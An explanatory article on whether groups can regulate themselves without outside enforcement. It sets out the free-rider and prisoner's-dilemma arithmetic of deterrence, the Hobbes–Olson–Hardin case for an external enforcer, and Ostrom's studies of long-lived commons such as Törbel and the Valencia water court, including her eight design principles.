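# Can groups regulate themselves without outside enforcement?

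## What self-regulation means and when breaking a rule pays

A group regulates itself when it makes its own rules, watches for breaches and penalises them. Fishing villages, professions, sports leagues and whole industries all do this. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such groups can get their members to follow the rules when no court, ministry or police force compels them. The question matters to governments, which regularly have to decide whether to police a fishery or a trade themselves, leave it to its members, or choose something in between.

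The alternative to self-regulation is external enforcement, in which a body that does not answer to the group compels or penalises its members. That body is usually the state, but not always. In *Self-Regulation and Human Progress*, Osborne gives the example of a hierarchical church, whose leaders can interfere in a local congregation's affairs, and contrasts it with denominations in which each congregation runs itself.

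Both arrangements differ from a plain absence of rules, such as a pasture where anyone may graze as many animals as they like. In *Governing the Commons*, a study of how communities manage shared natural resources, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) warned that analysts who see no government agency enforcing rules often conclude that nobody does. Osborne, who favours self-regulation, goes further and holds that all human dealings are regulated in some way, so the real choice is between kinds of regulation. But Osborne's sense of regulation includes language and cuisine, which keep a certain order although nobody polices them. The dispute about enforcement concerns a narrower sense, in which somebody writes a rule and somebody acts when a member breaks it.

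Many real arrangements mix self-regulation with outside enforcement, and they can be sorted by who writes the rules, who monitors compliance and who penalises violations. Businesses with a long-term contract write their own terms and often take disputes to a private arbitrator rather than a civil court. Athletic leagues hire their own monitors. Ostrom also describes a contract among herders in which the herders settle the terms themselves, each can veto a bad bargain, and an outside enforcer applies only what they have agreed. A group whose rules a court will uphold in this way has public backing, meaning that the state recognises its rules or is ready to step in if the group fails. Governments can also initiate such mixtures. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) discusses "meta-regulation", the deliberate effort to induce private firms to create their own internal rules.

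Misbehaviour here means breaking a rule for private gain in a way that harms someone else. A trader who takes payment and ships poor goods harms another member. A farmer who skips a turn at clearing the irrigation canal harms the whole group by reducing everybody's water supply. A factory that pollutes a river harms outsiders downstream. A cheated member has good reason to complain to the group, but members who all profit from polluting the river have little reason to stop one another, so harm to outsiders needs separate evidence.

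### Common pools, free riders and the prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory grew out of the study of common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and each person's use leaves less for others. A weather forecast is also hard to keep from people, but it isn't a common-pool resource because one person's use doesn't deplete it. Ostrom distinguishes the stock (the fishing ground) from the flow (the tons of fish taken from it). A renewable stock lasts only as long as average withdrawals don't exceed the average rate of replenishment.

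That gives every user a reason to free ride, or to benefit from others' restraint or effort without contributing their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when what each member receives depends mainly on what the others do, when a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns, and when one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. The temptation is stronger in larger groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he drops out, but that a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

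The usual model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners, held separately, who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Ostrom's version has two herders sharing a meadow. Each can graze half the number of animals the meadow can feed, or as many as will turn a private profit. In the table, the first number in each cell is herder A's profit and the second is herder B's.

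| | B keeps to the limit | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps to the limit, A earns 10 by doing the same and 11 by overgrazing. If B overgrazes, A loses 1 by keeping to the limit and earns 0 by overgrazing. A therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing in either case. The same is true for B, so both overgraze and earn nothing, although each could have earned 10. The one unit a member gains by breaking the rule once is the temptation, which economists write as g.

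In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is best whatever the others do, but that is not true of some free-rider problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who would happily avoid paying for a police service that millions of others fund, but would join a local patrol if there were no police. Ostrom objects to how people use the model. The prisoners cannot change the rules, because the district attorney sets them, but herders can talk to one another and may be able to agree on a limit and a fine.

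Even if a group agrees on a fine, somebody has to catch rule-breakers and collect it. Suppose that twenty herders share a pasture, and that reporting an overgrazer saves the group 40 but the person who reports loses 5 in time and goodwill. The reporter's share of the saving is only 2, less than the 5 lost, so every herder would like someone else to make the report. Leaving others to watch and punish rule-breakers in this way is called second-order free riding. Ostrom quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who asked why a selfish worker should ostracise colleagues who refuse to join the union, when the punisher bears the burden and all the members share the benefit. Rewarding the punishers raises the same problem again, since somebody must then pay for the rewards. So does drafting the rules in the first place.

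### The arithmetic of temptation

Whether a selfish member will keep a rule depends on a handful of quantities. Cheating once brings in g. The group catches the cheat with probability p. A member whom it catches pays a penalty F and loses membership, which was worth v in each period over and above life outside the group. Because people care less about later periods than about the present one, each further period counts for only a fraction δ of the one before it. Losing v in every future period therefore costs δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). Behaving pays if

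g ≤ p(F + δv/(1−δ)).

The parts of this calculation are standard. The terms p and F come from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), which treats offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The part about the future comes from the theory of repeated games. *Repeated Games* (Kandori 2006) explains that self-interested people often have an incentive to cheat if they meet only once, but can sustain cooperation if they deal with one another repeatedly. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives the condition for cooperation to last in a simple case where everyone sees every action and a single breach ends cooperation for good: the one-time gain from cheating must be no larger than δ/(1−δ) times what the cheat loses per period afterwards.

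*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) contains the closest published precursor of the whole inequality. In its model, workers can save effort by shirking, but the firm will dismiss them if it notices. They behave only if the chance of detection, times how much more the job is worth to them than unemployment, is at least the effort saved. If dismissed workers could immediately get equally good jobs, dismissal would do them no harm and everyone would shirk. Likewise, v is zero for a trade association whose expelled members can carry on business as before.

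Suppose a member can gain 100 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, fined 20 and expelled. Membership is worth 15 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the future membership lost through expulsion is worth 15 × 0.9/0.1, or 135. With the fine, a caught member loses 155 in total. The expected loss is half of that, 77.5, which is less than the gain of 100, so the member is better off cheating.

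Any one of four changes would reverse the result. If the group catches 65 of every 100 cheats instead of 50, the right side rises to 100.75, just enough that cheating no longer pays. If the group leaves detection alone and reduces the gain from cheating to 75, that gain is below 77.5 and the member does better by behaving. Raising the fine to 65 or making membership worth 20 per period would also be enough.

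The fine accounts for only 10 of the 77.5, and the threat of expulsion for the rest, so the group depends heavily on members who expect to stay. With δ at 0.8 the right side drops to 40, and for a member who is about to leave anyway it drops to 10. Shapiro and Stiglitz found the same pattern in the workplace, where firms with high turnover must pay more to prevent shirking. The example may overstate the deterrent, since it assumes expulsion for a first offence. A group that fines first offenders and expels only persistent ones should count the lost future at less than 135.

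The main positions on self-regulation emphasize different terms of the inequality. Those who think a group needs an outside enforcer emphasize F, the penalty, because a state can seize property or imprison people, while a village can do little more than fine or shun them. Those who think groups can enforce their own rules, Ostrom among them, mostly emphasize p, the chance of being caught, since people who work side by side easily notice one another's breaches. The argument from reputation depends on v and δ, the value of future dealings and the weight members give it. Those who want public authority behind self-regulation expect it to raise both p and F, because a group that fears a takeover watches its members more closely and a court can collect the group's fines. The last position is to keep g, the gain from cheating, small.

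### What the condition omits

The inequality describes a calculating egoist, Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest when honesty serves him best and cheats when it is safe. Most people are not quite like that. Ostrom notes that someone who has internalized a norm of keeping promises feels shame and guilt after breaking one, and also faces censure from others who share the norm. For such a person cheating is worth less than g, and a group of such people can manage with less monitoring. But feelings can also harm the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the fear of being a "sucker" can make people withhold a contribution even when contributing would benefit them.

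According to Ostrom, people making routine decisions often do not consider options that their community regards as wrong, so they do not weigh the gains and losses of breaking a rule unless a very large gain draws their attention to it.

Members may also misjudge their chance of getting caught, and enforcers may punish the wrong person. Ostrom illustrates the second error with the two herders. If an enforcer fines every overgrazer 2 units and fines nobody else, the reward for overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour falls from 11 to 9, and restraint, at 10, becomes the better choice. But if the enforcer judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, letting some of the guilty off and fining some of the innocent, restraint brings 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders then overgraze, pay fines, and end up worse off than with no enforcer. Accuracy has to exceed 75 per cent for restraint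 to be the better choice. Deterrence depends on the gap between the guilty member's chance of a penalty and the innocent member's, so using p alone in the inequality overstates deterrence in any group that makes mistakes of this kind.

The largest omission is the effort and expense of enforcement. On the inequality alone, a group could avoid nearly all monitoring by setting an enormous fine. With F at 1,000, catching one cheat in eleven would be enough. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that the simplest economic theories of crime predict that employers will combine huge penalties with almost no monitoring, yet employers spend heavily on monitoring. This is presumably partly because people cannot pay unlimited fines, and because a ruinous penalty for a small breach is hard to carry out, particularly when the accused may be innocent. Becker also reports a common view among people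 with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment affects offending more than its severity does. If they are right, a group cannot simply make up for a lower chance of punishment by making the punishment harsher.

So somebody has to watch for rule-breaking, which uses up part of what cooperation produces. Ostrom's herders each gain 10 by moving from mutual overgrazing to mutual restraint. An agreement is worth making only if each herder's share of the enforcement cost is less than 10.

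## The case that groups need an outside enforcer

The oldest answer to the question of who should punish rule-breakers is a power above the group. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this answer in *Leviathan* (1651), where he used it to justify having a government at all. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to lobbies, trade unions and pastures. Their arguments fit together as follows:

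1. A member gains by breaking the rule, although everyone loses if all members break it.
2. Promising to keep the rule does not remove that gain.
3. Punishment could remove it, but punishing is costly and benefits the whole group, so each member leaves it to others.
4. Therefore only an outside power can hold the group to its rules.

### Why breaking the rule pays

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an article mainly about population growth, Hardin (1968) uses the example of a pasture open to all. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small enough for the land for centuries. Once they no longer do, each herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The animal would also add to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he would bear only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the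 animal, and then another. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

Hardin's figures need one adjustment. If the owner of an extra animal gains 1 and the herdsmen together lose exactly 1, the group breaks even, so there is a tragedy only if the damage exceeds the gain. Suppose the damage is 4 and ten herdsmen share it equally. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.4, ending up 0.6 better off, while the group as a whole is 3 worse off. The owner still benefits from adding an animal if the total damage is anything below 10 with ten herdsmen, or below 100 with a hundred.

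*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) made the same point about groups whose members have to contribute something. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or rewards each of them separately for contributing. Many economists and political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of a farmer who would benefit from a tariff on imports. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues will hardly affect whether the tariff passes.

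Each member's share of a benefit shrinks as the group grows. If a campaign costs 30,000 and is worth 100,000 to an industry, one of two equal firms would pay for it alone, since its half is worth 50,000. One of ten equal firms would get back only 10,000, so it would not. Two firms also notice what the other does, which gives them a reason to bargain, whereas nobody in a large group notices when one member doesn't contribute. Olson therefore made an exception for small groups, although he expected even these to do less than would be best for them. Ostrom adds that Olson left the case of intermediate groups open and defined them by how noticeable each person's actions are, not by headcount. A village of several hundred might count as intermediate if neighbours can see one another's animals.

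### Why promises are not enough

Hobbes wrote in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." He gives the reasoning in chapter 14, where he considers two people who agree to do something for each other later. If no power can compel the second person to perform, whoever goes first is at an enemy's mercy, so any reasonable suspicion cancels the agreement. It can collapse even if both people meant to keep it. Once there is a power that punishes breaches, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the first person has to perform. An enforcer therefore gives honest people the assurance they need to keep their agreements, in addition to deterring dishonest people from breaking theirs.

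Hobbes thought only two things could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in keeping one's word. He considered pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, power or pleasure, which left fear. He believed that most people fear other people more than divine punishment, but that without a government they cannot tell who is stronger until they fight.

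Olson held that his conclusion applies even when a group's members all agree on what they want and how to get it.

Hardin separately argued against relying on conscience. In his view, a herdsman asked to hold back for the common good hears two messages: the others will openly condemn him if he refuses, and they will secretly think him a simpleton if he complies and stands aside while they exploit the pasture. Hardin also claimed that such appeals breed conscience out of the population. He was thinking of family size, where people who respond to the appeal leave fewer descendants, but he extended the claim to every commons. The extension is doubtful. Grazing fewer cattle may make a herdsman poorer, but he will not necessarily have fewer children or less scrupulous ones.

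### From punishment to an outside power

That leaves penalties, which members may fail to impose because of second-order free riding. The political theorist Michael Taylor accepts this step in the argument, although he rejects Hobbes's conclusion. In *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* (1987), he calls punishing a free rider a public good, meaning it benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped provide it.

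In Hobbes's solution, people agree with one another to hand their strength to one man or assembly, which can then terrify them all into keeping the peace. Some environmental writers of the 1970s took up the idea. Ostrom quotes William Ophuls, who wrote of "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", and Robert Heilbroner, who thought ecological problems might require "iron governments".

Taylor argues that the difficulty about punishment also applies to this solution, because forming and maintaining a state is a collective action problem. If people cannot cooperate well enough to fine a neighbour, it is hard to see how they could cooperate to found a government. The agreement that creates Hobbes's sovereign is also a promise made before there is a sovereign to enforce it.

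The best reply to Taylor's objection is that founding a state may not take cooperation. Hobbes allowed that a ruler can also gain power by conquest, and Olson thought that conquerors explain why anarchy is rare. A conqueror can collect more tax from people who live under law and order, so he has a reason to provide them. Olson argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that hunter-gatherer tribes could apparently secure a peaceful order by voluntary agreement, but large populations cannot. This answers Taylor's objection but weakens the case for an outside enforcer in another way, because a conqueror will enforce the rules that raise his revenue, which may not include a limit on grazing.

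### Which premises are about people

Part of the argument is about the situation people are in. A cheat keeps the whole gain but shares the loss with the group, and people who don't help punish cheats can't be excluded from the benefits of punishment. Another part is about motives: that people count only their own gains, feel little obligation to keep their promises, and get no satisfaction from punishing a cheat. The claim that people gain by breaking the rule depends on both parts.

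In Ostrom's example of two herders, the temptation to overgraze depends heavily on their motives. If they care only about profit, the temptation is 1, because a herder with a restrained neighbour earns 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. But Taylor reads Hobbes as assuming that people also care about their "eminence", the amount by which they outdo others. If a herder values his lead over his neighbour as highly as his profit, mutual restraint is still worth 10 to him, since neither herder is ahead. Overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour is now worth 23, a profit of 11 plus a lead of 12 over the neighbour's −1, so the temptation rises to 13.

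David Hume, as Taylor notes, credited people with a limited benevolence instead. Suppose a herder values his neighbour's profit at a tenth of his own. Mutual restraint is now worth 11 to him, and overgrazing while his neighbour holds back is worth 10.9, so he keeps to the limit without any enforcer. He also keeps to it if his neighbour overgrazes, because restraint is then worth 0.1 and overgrazing nothing. This result depends on the overgrazer gaining only 1 while his neighbour loses 11. If overgrazing brought a larger gain and did less harm, such mild goodwill would not be enough.

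Olson conceded that altruistic or irrational people might serve their group's interest, but thought this usually did not matter in practice. Hobbes defended his gloomier view by contrasting people with bees and ants, which live together without a government. People, he wrote, compete for honour, think themselves wiser than those in charge, and can talk one another into discontent. These claims, like the claim that members will not punish, are about how people behave, so experiments can test them.

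### When the outside enforcer makes mistakes

Ostrom's reply grants that the herders have a problem and asks what an outside agency would need in order to solve it. In her example, an agency that fines overgrazers 2 units has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. To see where that threshold comes from, let y be the chance that it fines a herder who overgrazes, and x the chance that it wrongly fines one who does not. Beside a restrained neighbour, restraint brings 10 − 2x on average and overgrazing 11 − 2y. Restraint is the better choice if

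10 − 2x > 11 − 2y, or y − x > 0.5.

If the other herder overgrazes, a herder gets −1 − 2x by keeping to the limit and −2y by overgrazing, so keeping to the limit is again better only when y − x > 0.5. If the agency judges each herder correctly with probability q, then y is q and x is 1 − q. The condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0.5, so overgrazing still gives the higher payoff unless q exceeds 0.75. At 70 per cent accuracy, both herders overgraze and each loses an average of 1.4 in fines.

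The more overgrazers an agency misses, the fewer restrained herders it can wrongly fine and still deter overgrazing. If it never fines a restrained herder, it can miss nearly half of the overgrazers, but if it misses a fifth of them, it must wrongly fine fewer than three in ten restrained herders.

The 75 per cent threshold applies only to a fine of 2, however, and a defender of outside enforcement could answer that the agency should raise the fine. The required accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent with a fine of 4, and to 55 per cent with a fine of 10. Innocent herders would then lose more to wrongful fines, but they could still be better off than without regulation. At 70 per cent accuracy and a fine of 4, two herders who both show restraint keep 8.8 each on average, whereas they earn nothing if both overgraze unregulated. Raising the fine fails to deter overgrazing only if the agency fines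 the innocent as often as the guilty. Ostrom's arithmetic shows that a careless enforcer can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that outsiders should stay away.

Her other objections apply whatever the size of the fine. The model assumes that the agency watches the herders at no cost and knows how many animals the meadow can feed. Herders who use the same meadow every year know its capacity fairly well and see what their neighbours do. An agency has to hire monitors and make sure they do their job. Hardin shared this last worry. He thought administrators "singularly liable to corruption" and called for ways to keep them honest.

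Ostrom's evidence comes from forests that governments nationalised in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India. Villagers there had limited their own harvesting, in some places for generations. After the takeover, some national agencies issued elaborate regulations but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and they paid their foresters so little that many took bribes. Forests that villages had kept under control became open to anyone. These cases show that a state can destroy rules that worked, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

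### Open access and governed commons

The forests also expose a gap in Hardin's example, which sets no limit on who may use the pasture or how many animals they may bring. Economists call this open access. Many real commons belong to a definite group that can keep strangers out and restrict its own members. Ostrom notes that the common lands of medieval England typically had a clear list of authorised users, fixed limits on what each could take, enforcement that took few resources, and local bodies that could change the rules. If an owner has to pay a fine for an extra animal on such land, he gains less than +1 from it. Hardin came to accept the criticism, and wrote in *Science* in 1998 that he should have called the commons in his article "unmanaged".

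With that word added, the argument leaves open who the manager must be. Even in the original article, Hardin recommends only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples are taxes, parking fines and laws against bank robbery, all imposed by governments, but a village meeting that votes to fine overgrazers would also fit the description.

Olson's examples support the same conclusion. Unions have made membership a condition of employment and used picket lines to control the supply of labour during strikes. American farm organisations collect much of their dues by deducting them from the rebates affiliated cooperatives pay farmers. Olson regards these devices as equivalent to taxes, but the groups or their affiliates run them. He also stresses that many groups never manage to do this. No major country has an organisation that most consumers belong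 to, and the unemployed have not organised to act together anywhere.

Hobbes's argument is about a condition of war, in which trusting the wrong person can be fatal. In a fishing village within a functioning state, a villager whose neighbour breaks a promise loses part of a season's catch. Even if people need a government to keep them from killing one another, it doesn't follow that every fishery needs government inspectors.

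The argument establishes that a rule people gain by breaking needs somebody to enforce it, at least if people are as selfish as the argument assumes. To show that the enforcer must be an outsider, one would also have to show that the group cannot give any member enough reason to do the job. Herders could, for instance, appoint one of themselves to count the animals and let him keep the fines. The cheats would then pay for the policing, but a guard who deterred everybody would collect no fines, so he would also need a wage.

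## The case that groups can enforce their own rules: Ostrom's commons

In the Alpine village of Törbel, the official who enforces the limit on cows may keep half of the fines he levies. Ostrom's 1990 book collects cases like this, in which people who share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal have made their own rules, watched one another and punished cheats for generations. No outside authority took part in day-to-day enforcement in any of her long-lived cases. She wanted to know why some groups succeed at this while others facing much the same temptation fail.

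Ostrom worked mostly from other people's fieldwork. By 1989 a colleague's bibliography listed nearly 5,000 studies of shared resources, from fields whose researchers seldom cited one another. She picked a small number that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results in detail. The youngest of the long-lived arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

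### Three puzzles

Economists can explain why a company or a state has rules. An entrepreneur keeps the profit that remains after paying everyone else, and a ruler keeps what remains of the taxes, so both gain from setting rules, checking that people follow them and punishing those who don't. In a group of equals, nobody has that incentive. Ostrom saw three puzzles in how such a group could organise itself.

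One puzzle is supply. Somebody has to work out the rules and persuade the others to accept them, even though members who don't help will benefit too. Members may also want different rules, since a limit that suits the owners of small boats can ruin the owners of trawlers. Another puzzle is commitment. An irrigator can easily promise in spring to take water only in his turn, but in a dry summer, taking it out of turn may save his whole crop, and his neighbours know this when they hear the promise. The last puzzle is monitoring, where the obstacle is second-order free riding. Everyone benefits when the rules are enforced, so each member would rather leave the work of enforcing them to others. Each puzzle makes the others harder. Without monitoring nobody can trust the promises, and without that trust there is no point in drafting rules.

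Her evidence on supply is the thinnest, because nobody knows how the Swiss or Spanish villagers first reached agreement. For a process she could observe, she turned to groundwater users around Los Angeles, who began with cheap steps such as an association for sharing information and built on them. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, later set out the calculation that each user faces. Let D be what a user expects to gain from the new rules compared with the old ones. The user has a reason to support the change only if

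D > C1 + C2 + C3,

where C1 is the time and effort of agreeing on the rules, C2 the short-term cost of changing how one fishes or farms, and C3 the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. A group can adopt the rules if this holds for every member of some coalition large enough to decide.

Suppose five fishers are considering a closed season that would cost each of them 6, and they expect gains of 12, 9, 8, 2 and −1. Three expect to gain more than the cost, so the proposal would pass by majority vote but fail if the group required unanimity. If it passed, the three winners would have to police two neighbours who were worse off under the closed season.

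### Keeping the rules while others do

Ostrom answers the commitment puzzle with a conditional promise. Each member agrees to keep the rules, except in emergencies, as long as most others in the same position do too and the result is better than if everyone took what they could. She drew on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that people pay their taxes fairly willingly if they believe that others are paying and that the government will keep its promises. Levi still thought coercion was essential, because it reassures willing taxpayers that others will have to pay too.

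A promise to follow the rules as long as others do is fairly safe to make. A farmer who waits his turn while others steal water will lose some, but once he notices the theft, he can follow the rules less strictly himself. Others can believe his promise if somebody is watching, because he knows they would probably catch him cheating and might start cheating in return.

Cooperation on these terms can survive some cheating, and how much depends on the harm each breach does. In the simplest models of repeated dealing, a single breach ends cooperation for good, but Ostrom knew of no real group that behaved like that. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone knew that nearly everyone else was sneaking into the common forest at night and cutting trees above the permitted size. The inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, the villagers stole only out of desperation,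 and the forest survived. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a severe drought made one broken dike so damaging that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended.

Someone who cooperates on condition that others do needs to know what they are doing, so he has his own reason to watch them. A member who patrols the canal and finds no thief learns that the others are keeping the rules and that he can safely do the same, though the usual view would count his evening as wasted. This makes second-order free riding less of a problem but does not remove it, because in a village where news travels quickly, he could stay at home and hear about it from whoever went. It therefore helps a great deal if watching takes little effort, and in many of the long-lived cases the rules made it easy.

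### Cows and cheese in Törbel

Törbel has about 600 inhabitants and lies on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom took her account of it from the anthropologist Robert Netting. The villagers own their grain fields, gardens and most hay meadows privately. They hold the summer pasture, forest, wasteland, irrigation channels and paths in common. In 1483, villagers formed an association to regulate the pasture, forest and wasteland. An outsider who bought land in the village did not gain the right to graze animals or cut timber, and the members decided whether to admit him.

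A rule from 1517, which Netting found still in force, forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter, so a farmer can't buy a herd in spring, fatten it on the common grass and sell it in autumn. The rule is easy to check because herdsmen look after all the village's cows together, and each family's herd has to be counted on arrival to work out its share of the summer's cheese. An extra cow earns its owner more cheese only if it is counted, and everyone can see the count.

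The villagers divide their timber in a similar way. The forester marks the trees that are ready for felling. Households form teams, cut the trees, haul the logs and pile them into roughly equal stacks, and then draw lots for the stacks. Nobody gains by making one stack larger, since he doesn't know which one he will get. Nobody may fell trees during the rest of the year, so anyone cutting one then is obviously breaking the rule.

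The rules are only part of the reason the pasture has stayed productive for centuries. Until the nineteenth century, the villagers married late, many never married and many emigrated, which limited the demand for land. Elsewhere in the Swiss Alps, where some form of common property covers about four-fifths of the alpine territory, researchers have rarely reported overuse. Where they did find it, either the limits on entry and grazing were too loose or several villages used one pasture without a joint set of rules.

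### Water turns in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written regulations. Some of the customs behind the regulations were already centuries old. The region gets little rain, and until the twentieth century no dam evened out the flow of the river Turia. Land that farmers had irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 carries a right to water in proportion to its area. Other land gets water only when it is abundant, or not at all.

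The farmers on each of seven main canals elect a syndic, or chief executive, who must farm land on that canal. He hires guards, called ditch-riders, and can impose fines. Every Thursday the syndics sit as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, outside Valencia cathedral. A farmer can bring a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic. Many onlookers attend the hearings, but no lawyers take part, and the syndic whose canal is involved has no say in the decision.

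In ordinary dry weather, water passes down each channel from farm to farm in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. He can't know exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on how much the farmers ahead of him take. As his turn gets closer, he works near the canal, where he can easily see what they are doing. Ostrom explains that a rotation brings together the two farmers with the most reason to cheat. The one whose turn is ending would like to run over and the one waiting would like to start early, but each is there for his own water, and his presence stops the other.

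The effect is stronger in Murcia and Orihuela, further south, where each farmer may draw water for a fixed length of time. If an irrigator in Murcia overruns his time, he takes water directly from the next farmer. If that water is worth 40, the next farmer saves all 40 by objecting, so he will object even if he loses 5 in the quarrel, and watching takes him almost no effort. In the earlier example of twenty herders, a report also saved the group 40, but the person who made it gained only 2 and lost 5.

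Fine books from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, a nearby irrigation district with a similar structure. They list 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. About 42 per cent were for attempts to get water illegally, and the rest were for harm to others, such as flooding a road or wasting water. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 in all. She compared this with about 200 recorded thefts a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the true number of thefts was four times as high, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

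That estimate probably makes the irrigators look somewhat more compliant than they were. It counts one opportunity to steal per rotation whether or not the farmer was short of water, and theft was presumably more common in the driest weeks. We can also learn little from it about p, the chance of getting caught, because nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed. But the guards were certainly busy, imposing more than one fine a day. They brought two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, so the farmers still needed paid guards even though they watched one another.

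Most fines were a few pennies or less, although the rules allowed much more. The syndic received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third. With fines that small, a farmer would hardly have reported a neighbour for the money.

### The eight design principles

The detailed rules varied widely. In Törbel the right to use the commons belongs to citizens, in the Japanese villages it belonged to households, and in Valencia it goes with the land. Ostrom looked for general features shared by the long-lived cases and found eight, which she called design principles. Each affects some part of the condition for following the rules, g ≤ p(F + δv/(1−δ)), though she did not derive them from an inequality. The condition weighs the temptation to break the rules (g) against the chance of getting caught (p), the penalty (F) and the value of future membership (v, discounted by δ).

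1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. Otherwise strangers can take whatever the members leave. Boundaries raise v, since expulsion means little if anyone may fish there anyway. They also raise δ, because members can expect to enjoy the results of their restraint. Ostrom thought open entry could push users' discount rate towards 100 per cent, which corresponds to a δ of 0.5. A membership worth 15 per period would then have a future value of only 15, compared with 135 when δ is 0.9.

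2. Rules that suit local conditions and relate what members take to what they contribute. These prevent the resentment and waste that come from a uniform rule, and they lower g because members have less to gain by evading a rule that suits their land. In Alicante, which has had a large dam since 1594, farmers know how much water is in store and can buy it by the hour. In a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines, the three that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials received 55 per cent of the water. A different division would have produced more rice, but when a researcher asked members about their main problems, none mentioned how the federation shared the water.

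3. A say in the rules. Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it, so the group can drop rules that no longer work. This keeps g down as conditions change. It can also raise p, because people who have tried to enforce a rule learn which rules are easy to enforce. Ostrom did not think that having agreed to a rule was enough to make people keep it.

4. Monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them. This raises p and guards against lazy or corrupt inspectors. In Valencia a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose his post. Some Japanese villages hired "detectives" to patrol the commons on horseback in pairs, while in others all the eligible men took turns.

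5. Graduated sanctions. F starts low and rises with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. A group thereby avoids alienating a member who has slipped once, and can still deal with somebody who treats small fines as the price of stealing.

6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. If each household must send one person for a day to clean the canal, somebody has to decide whether a child counts and whether four hours make a day. Otherwise people will send their weakest workers, and the group will punish honest mistakes. A good court also makes wrongful fines less likely, which strengthens deterrence.

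7. Recognition of the right to organise. The government does not challenge the group's right to make rules. Where it does, a member who has to pay a fine may persuade an official to cancel it, which reduces F to zero, and the group may be unable to expel him, so that he no longer risks losing v. A later summary, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, adds long-term rights to the resource, which would raise δ.

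8. Nested enterprises, for larger systems. Small groups run their own part of the system and join together for shared tasks. This keeps p high, because people can still see what their neighbours do, and it gives separate canals a way to settle conflicts. The Philippine federation had work teams of 5 to 10 people within associations of 20 to 73 members. Adding a layer does not always succeed, however. Sanchis Ibor, in *Las instituciones horizontales de gestión colectiva del riego*, examines a general irrigation syndicate that failed on Valencia's own river, the Turia, between 1850 and 1883.

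Recognition is a weak form of public backing. The state does not have to catch or punish anyone, but it must not overrule those who do.

### Why a small first fine can work

Ostrom noted that fines in the long-lived cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a thief could gain. A fine of a few pennies should not by itself stop a farmer whose crop is dying. In her explanation, a first offender in a group where most people keep the rules may well be an ordinary member in trouble. Catching him stops the theft, and he may have to give back what he took, so he keeps less of the gain. His neighbours hear about it, which damages his reputation. He also learns that the guards are alert and that other people are probably not getting away with theft either, so he has more reason to keep the rules in future.

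A heavy fine could make an offender resent the rules. It could also make people reluctant to report him, especially if they might need the same leniency another year. Suppose a guard reports half of all thieves when the fine is 10, but only one in twenty when it is 100, because he does not want to ruin his neighbours. The expected fine is 5 either way, but the guard exposes ten times as many thieves when the fine is smaller.

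The guard may also catch people who had a good reason to break the rules. A former detective in the Japanese village of Hirano recalled finding thirty people in the closed commons, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late and they would lose the crop. As punishment, the village required them to donate to the school. A severe penalty would have turned important families against the rules over what may have been the headman's mistake.

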